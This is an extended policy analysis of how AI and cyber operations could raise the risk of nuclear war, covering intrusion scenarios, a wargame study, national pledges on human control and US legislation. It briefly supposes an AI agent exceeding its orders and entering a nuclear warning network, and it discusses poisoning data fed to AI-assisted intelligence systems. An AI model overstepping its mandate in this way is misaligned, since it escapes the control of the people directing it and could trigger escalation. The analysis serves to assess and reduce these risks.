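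Geist and Lohn write that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable" to be dangerous, and that one that is nearly effective might be even more dangerous than one that already works. One reason may be that when a system is nearly effective, the weaker side still has weapons it can use but fears losing them soon. Even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles could badly damage a state's sense of security, according to a passage of their report quoted in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018).

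In Schelling's model, a state in this position overestimates *h*, the value of a surprise attack to its opponent. It therefore expects the opponent to strike at a lower level of suspicion than the opponent really would. It might respond by building more weapons. Geist and Lohn see Russia's Poseidon drone as a response to American counterforce weapons and missile defences. If they are right, Russia's interest in the drone does come from doubt about its ability to retaliate. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists other possible responses, including launch on warning and giving field commanders advance authority to fire.

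Some of these measures protect weapons from attack but make misuse or accidents more likely. A commander with advance authority to launch can retaliate after the capital is destroyed, but can also fire by mistake. Crews who use their radios less are harder to find, but leaders can't reach them as easily to cancel an order. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents.

False beliefs about a rival's AI surveillance are hard to correct. A country can see its rival launch hundreds of satellites or lay sensors across a sea, and it has time to respond. But it may see nothing if the rival runs better software on data already being collected. A rival that hasn't made such an advance can't easily prove so, because it would have to reveal what its software can find.

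## How a cyber intrusion could lead to nuclear use

A government that finds an intruder in its nuclear command network has to guess what the intruder wants, because a rival that is only spying can't prove it. That guess could lead to a nuclear decision. In a hypothetical example, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are on the fifth day of a crisis over an island. A's technicians find an unknown program at a ground station that receives data from A's early-warning satellites. The station also supplies data to A's conventional missile defences and carries everyday military messages. Everything still works, but A's leader wants to know within hours whether B is about to attack.

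### Spying or sabotage

A can infer little about B's plans from when it found the program. Most serious cyberattacks need months or years of preparation inside the target network, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), a study of a possible crisis between the United States and China. If B planted the program, it probably did so long before the crisis. A's technicians may have found it now only because they are searching harder.

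Preparing an attack looks much like spying, since in both cases the intruder breaks in, maps the network and hides. A's technicians can check when the program arrived, how carefully its makers hid it and whether it has recently been exchanging more messages with its controller. But extra messages could mean that an attack is near or just that B wants more intelligence. As Acton points out in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), even if the program can only copy data, B could send a destructive one through the same gap until A closes it. The hackers who cut off power to part of Ukraine in 2015 may have begun by spying.

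B might have a defensive reason to spy on the station, such as checking that A isn't preparing to launch, but B can't easily reassure A. Admitting the intrusion would help A to end it, and A might not notice if B broke a promise to do no damage. A would also worry that stolen data might reveal where its mobile missiles are. When a country finds an intruder, it knows that some of its defences have failed, whereas it seldom knows whether a satellite has seen through its camouflage.

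American officials have reacted strongly to spying even outside a major crisis. After Russian hackers got into unclassified US networks in 1998 and 1999, the deputy secretary of defense, John Hamre, told members of Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war".

A may also suspect an attack when there is none. If an old part fails at the station that evening, operators may blame the program, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves. Acton adds that a good cyberattack might leave no trace, so a state that thinks highly of its rival's hackers could believe, without any evidence, that it was under attack.

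### Conventional or nuclear target

Even if B's planners were interested only in A's conventional missile defences, they would have entered a system that A's nuclear warning also depends on. This overlap is a form of "entanglement", a term the Carnegie Endowment also uses for missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and for non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems.

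*For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons pose a greater threat to command systems than before. The United States increasingly relies on systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, as China and Russia probably do. Cost-cutting since the Cold War has left the American system with fewer backups. And all three countries are developing plans to attack such systems in a conventional war.

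Acton uses the term "incidental attack" for an attack made for purely conventional reasons on a system that nuclear and conventional forces share. Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* quotes his example, in which Russia attacks American warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past defences in Europe. The attack looks to Washington like preparation for nuclear war.

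A state can make this mistake even if it is sure its nuclear forces would survive an attack. The United States has little fear of being disarmed, but it might still take interference with its warning system as a sign of a coming nuclear attack. In 2018 its government said it might use nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on NC3. The risk is greater for a state that plans to launch on warning, because without its sensors it may lose its missiles before it can fire them.

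B's software could also reach the station by accident, after spreading from a conventional network. Planners can estimate how far a bomb might miss its target, but predicting where software will spread is much harder because they can't test it on the enemy's real network. Completely separating conventional and nuclear networks is also difficult. According to Acton, every nuclear power except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry both kinds of weapon, and these may connect the two networks.

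The danger of sharing systems between nuclear and conventional forces depends partly on the network's layout. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a few large hubs serving both forces create the highest risk of inadvertent escalation, in which a deliberate act unintentionally escalates a conflict. Many small, overlapping stations are harder to knock out, but their complexity makes accidents more likely. Separate networks of many small stations would be the most resilient but the most expensive.

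The United States has many different sensors, but increasingly sends their data to central hubs, where AI helps sort it. Schneider thinks tampering with this data is more likely and more dangerous than an attack that shuts a hub down. Operators who find a few false readings may stop trusting the rest.

### Who sent it, and on whose orders

B is the obvious suspect, but A may have other enemies with reasons to break in. Investigators can usually identify an intruder more confidently with more time, but a leader in a crisis may not have that time. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had hacked its military networks. Officials assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the hackers turned out to be teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

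A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear states. During the Cold War, some American strategists worried that China might secretly fire on one or both superpowers so that each would blame the other. Acton calls that fear absurd, because China had nothing to gain from such a war, but he thinks cyber operations make an accidental version plausible. A third state might break into one nuclear state's network to spy for its own reasons, and the victim might blame the other nuclear state.

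The security scholar James Johnson is more concerned about deliberate provocation. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that technology is making it an easier option for a hostile group than getting a nuclear weapon. In a shorter version, Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, he describes three fictional cases:

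- A group attacks two nuclear states at once, and each blames the other.
- Someone floods social media with false satellite images of one state's missile launchers on the move.
- A state hires hackers to plant a fake video in a rival's AI-assisted intelligence system, showing another country's generals planning an attack.

In all three cases, the deceived government strikes first. This is the most doubtful step, because a leader would have to risk nuclear war on unconfirmed evidence. Johnson accepts that analysts might expose the false images in time, or that the accused state might reassure its rival privately. He also thinks an attack on warning satellites and radars is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now, but expects AI to change this. The accidental version needs fewer assumptions, since states already spy on each other's military networks and American officials blamed the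 wrong country in 1998.

AI agents make it harder to know who decided on an intrusion. Suppose B's military told an agent to map A's supply network, and the agent followed a connection to the warning station. B's leader could truthfully deny having ordered this, but A would have no way to tell the denial from a lie. B might not know what had happened until someone read the agent's records. The accidental hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 makes such a mistake believable, though there is no publicly known case of an agent accidentally entering a nuclear command network.

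### The leader's choice

A's leader can have the technicians remove the program, call B on a hotline, put nuclear forces on alert, give commanders advance authority to launch, attack B's hackers or, in the extreme case, use nuclear weapons. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* describes two ways an intrusion could lead a state to use force. A leader might see the intrusion itself as a serious threat, or might find it tolerable but already have other reasons to escalate. The leader might also hold back, either because the threat seems to be mostly bluster or because it seems serious but not worth a war.

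A simple model shows how the intrusion could increase the pressure to strike first. Let *p* be the chance, in the leader's opinion, that B will launch a nuclear attack. Let *L*₁ be A's loss if A strikes first, and *L*₂ its loss if B does. Waiting then has an expected loss of *p* × *L*₂, so a leader who only wants to lose as little as possible strikes first if

*p* × *L*₂ > *L*₁.

If *L*₁ is 80 and *L*₂ is 100 on some scale of harm, the leader strikes only if *p* is above 0.8. But the intruder may be able to block A's retaliation, which would leave A unable to destroy B's remaining weapons or bargain over how the war ends. If this raises *L*₂ to 130, the threshold falls to about 0.62.

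The discovery may also raise *p*. Suppose the leader had put *p* at 30 per cent, and that B would be in the network 90 per cent of the time if it were planning an attack and 60 per cent of the time if it weren't, because states spy on each other anyway. The discovery should then raise *p* only to 39 per cent. A leader who doesn't know how common spying is might think that a peaceful B would be there only 10 per cent of the time, and would raise *p* to 79 per cent, which is just below the old threshold but well above the new one. Specialists who could correct this mistake may not be present when the leader decides.

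The model leaves out a lot. It treats striking and waiting as the only choices, although waiting often gives A time to repair the network and learn more. It takes *p* as fixed, but A's own alert could frighten B and raise *p*. It also assumes that the intrusion changes only *L*₂, but striking first becomes riskier too if A can no longer be sure its launch orders will get through. If that raises *L*₁ from 80 to 104, the threshold returns to 0.8.

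The intruder's threshold also falls, as in Schelling's model. If B expects to block A's retaliation and B's *L*₁ drops to 40 while its *L*₂ stays at 100, B's threshold is 0.4.

### A wargame with 580 players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a wargame to test how people behave as both intruder and victim. They ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the US Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Argentina and Thailand. About 71 per cent of players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years' professional experience.

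Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country. In the first scenario, an equally strong nuclear neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and took the region over. In the second, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first. The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit (a way to attack the neighbour's NC3), a vulnerability (a way for the neighbour to attack theirs), both, or neither. Either attack would probably work and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time.

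| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | None provided | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | None provided | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9 per cent did in the second, all of them teams that had the exploit. If the four groups were about the same size, 21 per cent is about six teams and 11 per cent about three, so the difference may be due to chance.

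In the vulnerability-only group, where teams knew they were vulnerable, 60 per cent of players in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said that this made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some explained that they weren't sure their weapons would work, as in the version of the model in which the intrusion also raises *L*₁. No team's written plan gave fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

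The exploit made teams bolder. Many players thought a cyberattack on NC3 was less escalatory than other options because it was covert. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit included one in their plans for the second scenario, even though they had none. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces or their command system in that scenario, 20 relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and four planned only other attacks. Players had read almost the same warnings of uncertainty about the exploit as about the vulnerability, but they tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability.

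Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer conclude that overconfidence in an exploit is more dangerous than fear of a vulnerability. They also see signs of the pressure Gartzke and Lindsay described to follow up secret access with other military action before the access disappears. But many vulnerable teams also created slower-acting risks by deciding to give lower commanders authority to launch or to automate retaliation. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a successful attack on its NC3, even without a nuclear attack. In the ground station example, a misreading of B's program could lead to a nuclear launch under such an order.

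The researchers made the exploit far more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether cyber operations would matter even in the worst case. The teams had no live opponent, so the game couldn't show how a rival would respond to an alert or an air strike. The teams also knew who could attack them and what the attack would do. We can therefore learn little from the game about how a leader would act without knowing whether an intruder is spying, which state sent it or whether anyone ordered it.

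### The record of cyber escalation

Real cyber operations have rarely led to escalation. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, in which most responses were minor and close in severity to the original incident. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases in which a state responded to hackers with military force, both against non-state groups: American drone strikes on members of Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas in 2019. The same two researchers wrote in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Lonergan and Lonergan, 2023) that no cyberattack had yet caused an escalatory spiral.

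They give four reasons. A state may not have a suitable cyberattack ready when it wants to retaliate. The attack's effects would be uncertain and often small. Using it might reveal secrets or end a useful source of intelligence. And few cyberattacks do enough harm to justify a military response.

More recent wargames support the same conclusion. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) analysed 394 games with 1,090 players, who could change a planned attack after hearing other players' threats. Threats were as likely to stop a cyberattack as a conventional one, though players made them much less often against cyberattacks. Booth and Reddie conclude that cyber operations may be less destabilising than people feared.

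This record is good evidence about everyday spying and sabotage, but much weaker evidence about NC3. The fourth reason in particular may not apply there. A power cut does limited harm, but a state that believes it is losing its ability to retaliate may think its survival is at stake. The Lonergans themselves treat threats to NC3 as one of the few ways a cyber operation might cause inadvertent escalation.

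Most of the recorded incidents also happened outside a major crisis. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* notes that, as of 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber weapons in the mid-2000s. There appear to be no public cases of the most relevant situation, in which a nuclear power finds an intruder in its command network while it fears an attack. We can't infer how a leader would behave in that situation from hundreds of calm responses to ordinary hacking.

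### What AI could add

AI has already made some intrusions cheaper and faster. If this leads to more intrusions, more should be discovered. Suppose that five groups are trying to get into A's warning network and that A has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of them during a crisis. A then has a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one. With ten groups, the chance rises to 65 per cent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has shown publicly that AI has increased the number of intruders in NC3.

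A larger number of intruders could also make each discovery less alarming, but only if A's leaders know how common intrusions are. If several countries and criminal groups are constantly trying to get in, an unknown program is weaker evidence that B is planning a war.

Faster AI could shorten the time between breaking in and doing damage. A's technicians might decide at noon that an intruder is only spying, and an AI agent could have a destructive program ready by evening. But A could also use AI to work out what an unknown program does before A's leader has to decide how to respond. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

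AI may also make intruders harder to identify. Investigators often look for a group's habits, such as its favourite tools or working hours, and these clues may disappear if an AI agent does most of the work. Criminals and state-sponsored groups already use the same AI attack tool, Artex. However, an attacker who rents a commercial model leaves records with the company that runs it, as the group using Claude did in 2025. An attacker can avoid this by running an open model on its own computers.

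## What nuclear-armed states do and promise

Each nuclear-armed state chooses how much AI to put into its own command system. Seven of the nine have publicly promised or endorsed some form of human control, while North Korea and Israel appear to have said nothing on the subject. It is much harder to find out what any of the nine are doing, and most of what is public comes from the United States.

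In January 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Some later statements go further. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects them and describes a "broad but loose consensus". Governments have not agreed on definitions or on what AI tools may do in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle into effect.

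### The United States

American officials say they want more AI to support their nuclear forces. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions. The clearest examples of AI in missile warning are NORAD's Pathfinder and the Space Force's software for recognising missiles.

These projects are documented, but the public does not know whether a trained model already contributes to the assessment officers must make by minute 4 of Blair's timetable, or whether planners use language models when drafting strike options. Given Shanahan's point about summaries written for unrelated purposes, even the government may not know all the places where AI output enters the system.

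Two orders in 2026 directed the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, issued an AI strategy stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth also ordered a policy under which suppliers must let the military put their models to "any lawful use", according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon retaliated with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

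The policy matters for nuclear weapons, even though that dispute was not about them. A supplier that barred its model from nuclear command would have to drop that restriction unless the law already banned the use. The limits would then come from the government's own rules, so their exact wording would matter more.

President Trump signed the second order, a national-security memorandum on AI, on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 120 days to speed up its adoption of the most advanced models from several suppliers (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomous weapons, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum requires systems to be reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable (Washington Examiner, *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet*, 2026). These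 provisions cover military AI in general, so their effect on nuclear command is uncertain. The most likely effect is indirect, through faster adoption of AI in the intelligence and planning offices that supply it.

Testing is on a slower schedule. The defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to finish assessing its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have fewer users than that. A tool for a small group of nuclear planners could easily fall below the threshold.

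In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the final decision to warning, intelligence and advice. Two years earlier, General O'Shaughnessy had proposed limiting people's role in missile detection to supervision. That would be hard to reconcile with the 2022 wording, because detection is surely critical to informing a president.

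The Trump administration repeated the promise in different words in May 2026, in its report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The report promised a human in the loop "in all cases", both when informing the president's decisions and when carrying them out. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation, and the administration probably meant it as one. But the new wording drops the phrase "all actions critical to", which had put a person at every critical step. A single officer who reads the output of a chain of models and passes it on might now be enough. The new wording also has an advantage, because officials can't avoid it by deciding that a step isn't critical.

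Congress chose narrower wording in section 1638 of the defence act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. The section also covers the checks that an order is genuine, which is useful because much depends on the software that carries them out. But the principle of human action applies only once the president has decided, so it does not cover the software that shaped the decision. The section is also a statement of policy rather than a ban, since it uses "should not" instead of "shall not".

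### Russia and China

Russia has officially announced the Poseidon underwater drone, which presumably has to navigate for long periods without instructions. It is not publicly known whether Poseidon uses machine learning. The claim that Perimeter still works comes from a former commander, Viktor Yesin, and leaves unclear whether the system now uses AI. Horowitz infers from Russia's interest in uncrewed delivery systems that it is more willing than the United States to automate nuclear weapons. Russia appears to have given no official account of AI in missile warning or in advice to the president.

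In December 2024 Russia told the United Nations that it considered human control of AI-enabled weapons "an important constraint" and that the human who decides to use force is responsible for that decision. But it opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human control and judgement" into international agreements, because international law doesn't clearly define them.

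The objection has some merit. A state that promises "meaningful" control can later claim that its own arrangement was meaningful, and nobody can prove otherwise. Undefined terms can also let a hostile government accuse others of violations over conduct they never agreed to prohibit. But the usual remedy is to negotiate a definition, and rejecting each proposed term makes that harder.

In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia said that people's involvement and judgment have a "decisive role" where nuclear weapons are concerned, with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. These words are no better defined than the ones Russia opposed, although a national report does not bind anyone as an agreement would. "Decisive" is also weaker than "exclusive". A system in which software does nearly everything and a general approves the result could fit the description.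 (The Arms Control Association relies on unofficial machine translations of both Russian documents, so fine distinctions between single words are risky.)

Even less is public about China. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a move towards launching on warning, which would give China a reason to process warning data faster, but the idea that it would use AI for this is only an inference. Senators Coons and Reed (2026) write in a summary of their bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, that China and Russia are putting AI into their armed forces at an accelerating pace. They give no evidence about nuclear command, and they are arguing for faster American adoption. The Chinese papers on finding submarines with AI show research interest, which is far from a working system.

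China made its clearest statement on human control of nuclear weapons jointly with the United States in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the two countries' first such statement at leader level, but it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Biden has since left office.

A year later, in a white paper on arms control, China said it was essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" stay under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, but they are presumably among the relevant systems. Preventing unauthorized actions is close to what American officials call negative control. A warning centre or a program that drafts options is not a weapons system, so China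 could automate either without breaking this promise.

### Britain and France

Britain and France publish very little about AI in their nuclear command systems. In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised that "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. The quoted words suggest that officials expected some use of AI, or at least wanted to leave room for it, but they do not establish that Britain had any such system in service.

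Two months later, in a joint paper to that year's NPT review conference, Britain, France and the United States promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This promise is much stronger than Britain's earlier wording, under which a prime minister could keep political control while relying completely on a model's assessment of an attack. France referred to the commitment in its own report to the 2026 conference.

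Britain probably gives up less by making this promise than a state with vulnerable silos would. Its nuclear weapons are all on submarines, which can wait for orders, so the government has little to gain from taking people out of the warning chain to save three minutes. Much the same applies to France, which also has missile submarines at sea.

### India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. These four states therefore don't submit the reports in which the other five nuclear-armed states have described their policies.

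In February 2026 India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". The phrase "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" is broader than the wording of the Biden–Xi statement, because it could cover decisions to put missiles on alert or move warheads as well as decisions to fire. Neither statement addresses the information used to make those decisions.

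Pakistan's position is less clear. In a statement to the UN, it noted that some states had promised meaningful human control over nuclear use, which it called "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse". It did not explicitly promise to follow the principle itself. The NPT defines "nuclear-weapon states" as the five countries that tested a weapon before 1967, so Pakistan may have been addressing only them.

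But Pakistan also endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a document from a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, as did the United States, Britain and France. The Blueprint uses nearly the same words as the three countries' 2022 paper, including "informing and executing". Pakistan has therefore made one of the broadest promises of any nuclear power, yet Horowitz names it as a state that might be tempted to automate because it feels vulnerable. If he is right, the breadth of a government's promise is not a reliable sign of how tempted it will be to break it.

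Neither country appears to have published an official account of AI in its nuclear command. Both have a reason to want faster warning, since missiles fired across their border may arrive within minutes, but that does not show that either has built anything.

The only public evidence on North Korea is analysts' reasoning about what a small, frightened nuclear power might do. Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons, so it is unlikely to explain how it controls them. Its use of AI to select targets in Gaza shows that it has technical ability and is willing to use AI in conventional war.

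### What each wording leaves open

All these statements would be hard to square with a machine that chose to start a nuclear war on its own authority. They differ over less dramatic arrangements. The table applies the plain meaning of the words to three of them:

- a leader switches on a system in advance, and it later fires without asking anyone, as the fullest version of Perimeter would have done;
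- software carries out a leader's order from the war room to the missile with no further human action;
- a model assesses a warning or drafts the options, and nobody checks its work before the leader sees it.

"Arguable" means that a government could claim to be keeping its word and critics could reasonably disagree.

| Statement | Advance authority to a machine | Order carried out with no human step | Unchecked warning or advice |
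|---|---|---|---|
| American, British and French paper (2022), and the 2024 Blueprint | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out if the step is "critical" |
| US report to the NPT conference (2026) | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out, though one reviewer may be enough |
| Section 1638 (defence act for 2025) | Against US policy | Against US policy | Open |
| Biden and Xi (2024) | Arguable | Open | Open |
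| Chinese white paper (2025) | Arguable | Arguable | Open |
| Russian report to the NPT conference (2026) | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| Indian statement (2026) | Arguable | Open | Open |

The first column shows the most serious gap in promises about "the decision". A leader who turned on an automatic system during a crisis could say that a human had made the decision in advance. Critics would reply that the leader had decided on a policy, but a machine had decided that an attack was happening. The 2022 paper avoids this argument because it also requires human control over the actions that inform and execute the decision, which include detecting the attack.

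The 2022 paper has its own weakness, which is that the word "critical" can be read broadly or narrowly. If a model condenses 400 intelligence reports into a page, a government could call that critical because the page may be all the president sees, or clerical because the full reports are still available. The same ambiguity applies to software that translates intercepted messages or ranks satellite pictures for an analyst to review. The three governments have not published a list of critical actions, so outsiders can't tell which actions they consider critical.

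Requiring a "human in the loop" doesn't solve this problem either. The Pentagon's 2012 definition describes a weapon that needs a person to select and authorise specific targets. That is clear enough for a missile battery, but it doesn't cover an AI model that summarises intelligence, because a summary has no target. A person could be in the loop of such a model by checking every source, reading only its conclusion, or pressing a button to send the summary on. Whether any of these would be enough in a crisis depends on time, training and independent information, none of which appears in the national statements.

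The promises also cover only a state's control over its own weapons. A government could keep every promise and still use AI to track another country's submarines or break into its command network. Either could make that country fear a first strike.

Outsiders have no good way to check these statements. They can count missiles in satellite images, but they can't see whether an officer or a program wrote an assessment. The statements still have some value inside a government. An American officer who objects to an automated warning system can point to the president's policy, and a contractor has to design systems that comply with it. Both effects would be stronger if the policy were law.

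### The American defence bill for 2027

Members of the U.S. Congress have tried since 2023 to ban AI from launching nuclear weapons. The *AI Guardrails Act of 2026*, a Senate bill from March 2026, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating a nuclear weapon". A bill that Senators Coons and Reed introduced on 8 June would instead stop AI from making the decision to launch.

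A law would need both words, "decision" and "execution", to cover two cases. In the first, a president orders a strike and an AI system then sends the order, checks the codes and fires the missiles. A ban on AI in "execution" would cover this, but a ban on AI in the "decision" would not, because a person had already decided. In the second, a model picks the moment to strike and the crews do what it recommends. No AI has executed anything, but critics could fairly say that one had made the decision.

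Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, introduced on 2 June, covers an earlier stage of the process. Liang says it would ban AI for nuclear targeting. Its oversight section also lists AI that selects nuclear targets or carries out a launch as a "high-consequence" use. Before the Pentagon could put such a system into operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests, that its limits were known and that it had a fallback if it failed. Congress would normally receive notice 15 days beforehand.

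Gillibrand's bill also comes closest to defining useful human control. The responsible person would need training in how the system fails, enough information to understand its important recommendations, and the "practical ability" to override it. But the bill would require that information only "to the extent technically feasible", and it may not be feasible to provide much of it for a large language model.

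The Senate Armed Services Committee largely followed Coons and Reed when it finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. The Republican majority accepted the language into the main text. According to Liang, it would prohibit using AI and autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", but would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes the same draft as essentially banning the use of AI "to launch nuclear weapons". This reading is broader because it could also cover carrying out the order, and Pentagon lawyers may likewise disagree about what the text prohibits.

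Other parts of the draft could matter as much for nuclear safety. The Pentagon would have to keep a record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Operators would need to be able to monitor and shut down autonomous and AI systems. The Pentagon's independent testing office would check that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft's ban on AI covers only launch decisions, and the draft also encourages the military to use AI as much as it can.

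The House took a lighter approach. The committee version of its bill required the Pentagon to update its own policy within a year and to identify the human commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force, but left most of the details to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

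The House and Senate must pass the same text before the president can sign it, and in December they failed to agree on one. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language. The same day, House leaders produced a separate bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, which includes sections on protecting weapons from cyberattack and securing the data AI systems use. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026), reported the next morning that the compromise appeared to have collapsed and that it was unclear how the chambers would reconcile their bills.

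Early coverage, such as Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026), focused on money, aircraft and munitions and did not make clear whether either December text keeps the Senate committee's ban. As of 9 December 2026, the ban was not law, and the United States still relied on section 1638 and on the administration's promise, which a later president could change without asking Congress.

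## Proposed safeguards and agreements

A law that stopped AI from launching nuclear weapons would prevent only one of the failures that could lead to nuclear war. Separate remedies are needed to keep a false warning from reaching a president, keep an intruder out of a warning centre, and help two governments explain a computer fault to each other in a crisis. A state can make some of the proposed changes to its own systems on its own. Others require an agreement with a rival, and neither side could easily check that the other was keeping it.

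### Finding weaknesses before a crisis

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, periodic check of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct reviews that cover AI. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately and that human judgment remains central. With AI, all three assumptions may be wrong. The people who build the most advanced models generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand the models.

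Nikita Gryazin's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (European Leadership Network, 2026) suggests that reviewers ask whether someone could corrupt a model's data or output, whether it is clear who is responsible for each step, and whether people can still interrupt or override an automated process. The reviewers would also have to look beyond the command system itself, since AI-written summaries can reach it from other offices.

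A review mainly takes up the time of people who know both AI and nuclear operations and have the necessary security clearances. Its findings would list weaknesses that any foreign intelligence service would want to know, so officials may restrict them so tightly that few people can act on them. If a government holds a review every five years and replaces a model every six months, nine out of ten versions will enter service without a review. Reviews would therefore have to take place after each major change as well as on a regular schedule. Other countries can learn that a review took place, but not whether it was done well.

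A risk-assessment framework for NC3 would help reviewers decide what to examine first. Suppose analysts use a translation model 100,000 times a year, it makes a serious mistake 1 per cent of the time, and people miss 1 per cent of those mistakes, leaving ten uncaught errors a year. If a warning model makes 100 assessments a year and errs once in 1,000, and people miss half its errors, one would go uncaught every 20 years on average. The warning model still deserves attention first, because its one error could reach a president with minutes to decide, while somebody may have days to correct a translation. The framework would therefore need to score the harm an error could do and the time available to correct it, as well as how often errors occur. The numbers for rare events would be guesses, and presenting them without that caveat could make a risky system look safe.

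The European Leadership Network is trying to turn such general advice into specific rules through its *Firebreaks* project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The Carnegie Corporation of New York is funding the project. The partners describe earlier recommendations as "tentative and scattershot". They plan to list possible policies, test them in tabletop exercises for the United States, and then ask experts on other nuclear powers whether the policies would work there. No results appear to be public yet.

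### Keeping AI out of certain tasks

The simplest rule would bar AI from making the final decision to launch. A broader rule could also bar it from checking launch codes, switching on automatic retaliation or estimating whether a rival is about to attack. It could still allow uses whose results an analyst can check, such as translating messages or finding missile launchers in satellite images.

A government that barred AI from certain tasks would give up any help AI might have offered with them, and would have to decide where each task begins. If a model may sort intelligence but not estimate intent, a summary that highlights ten alarming reports out of 400 could still influence the estimate. Limits on tasks therefore need to be paired with a rule for labelling AI's work. Gryazin's minimum is that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, can question its assumptions, and have the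 authority and time to disregard it. Outsiders couldn't verify that a government was meeting these conditions or keeping AI out of the barred tasks.

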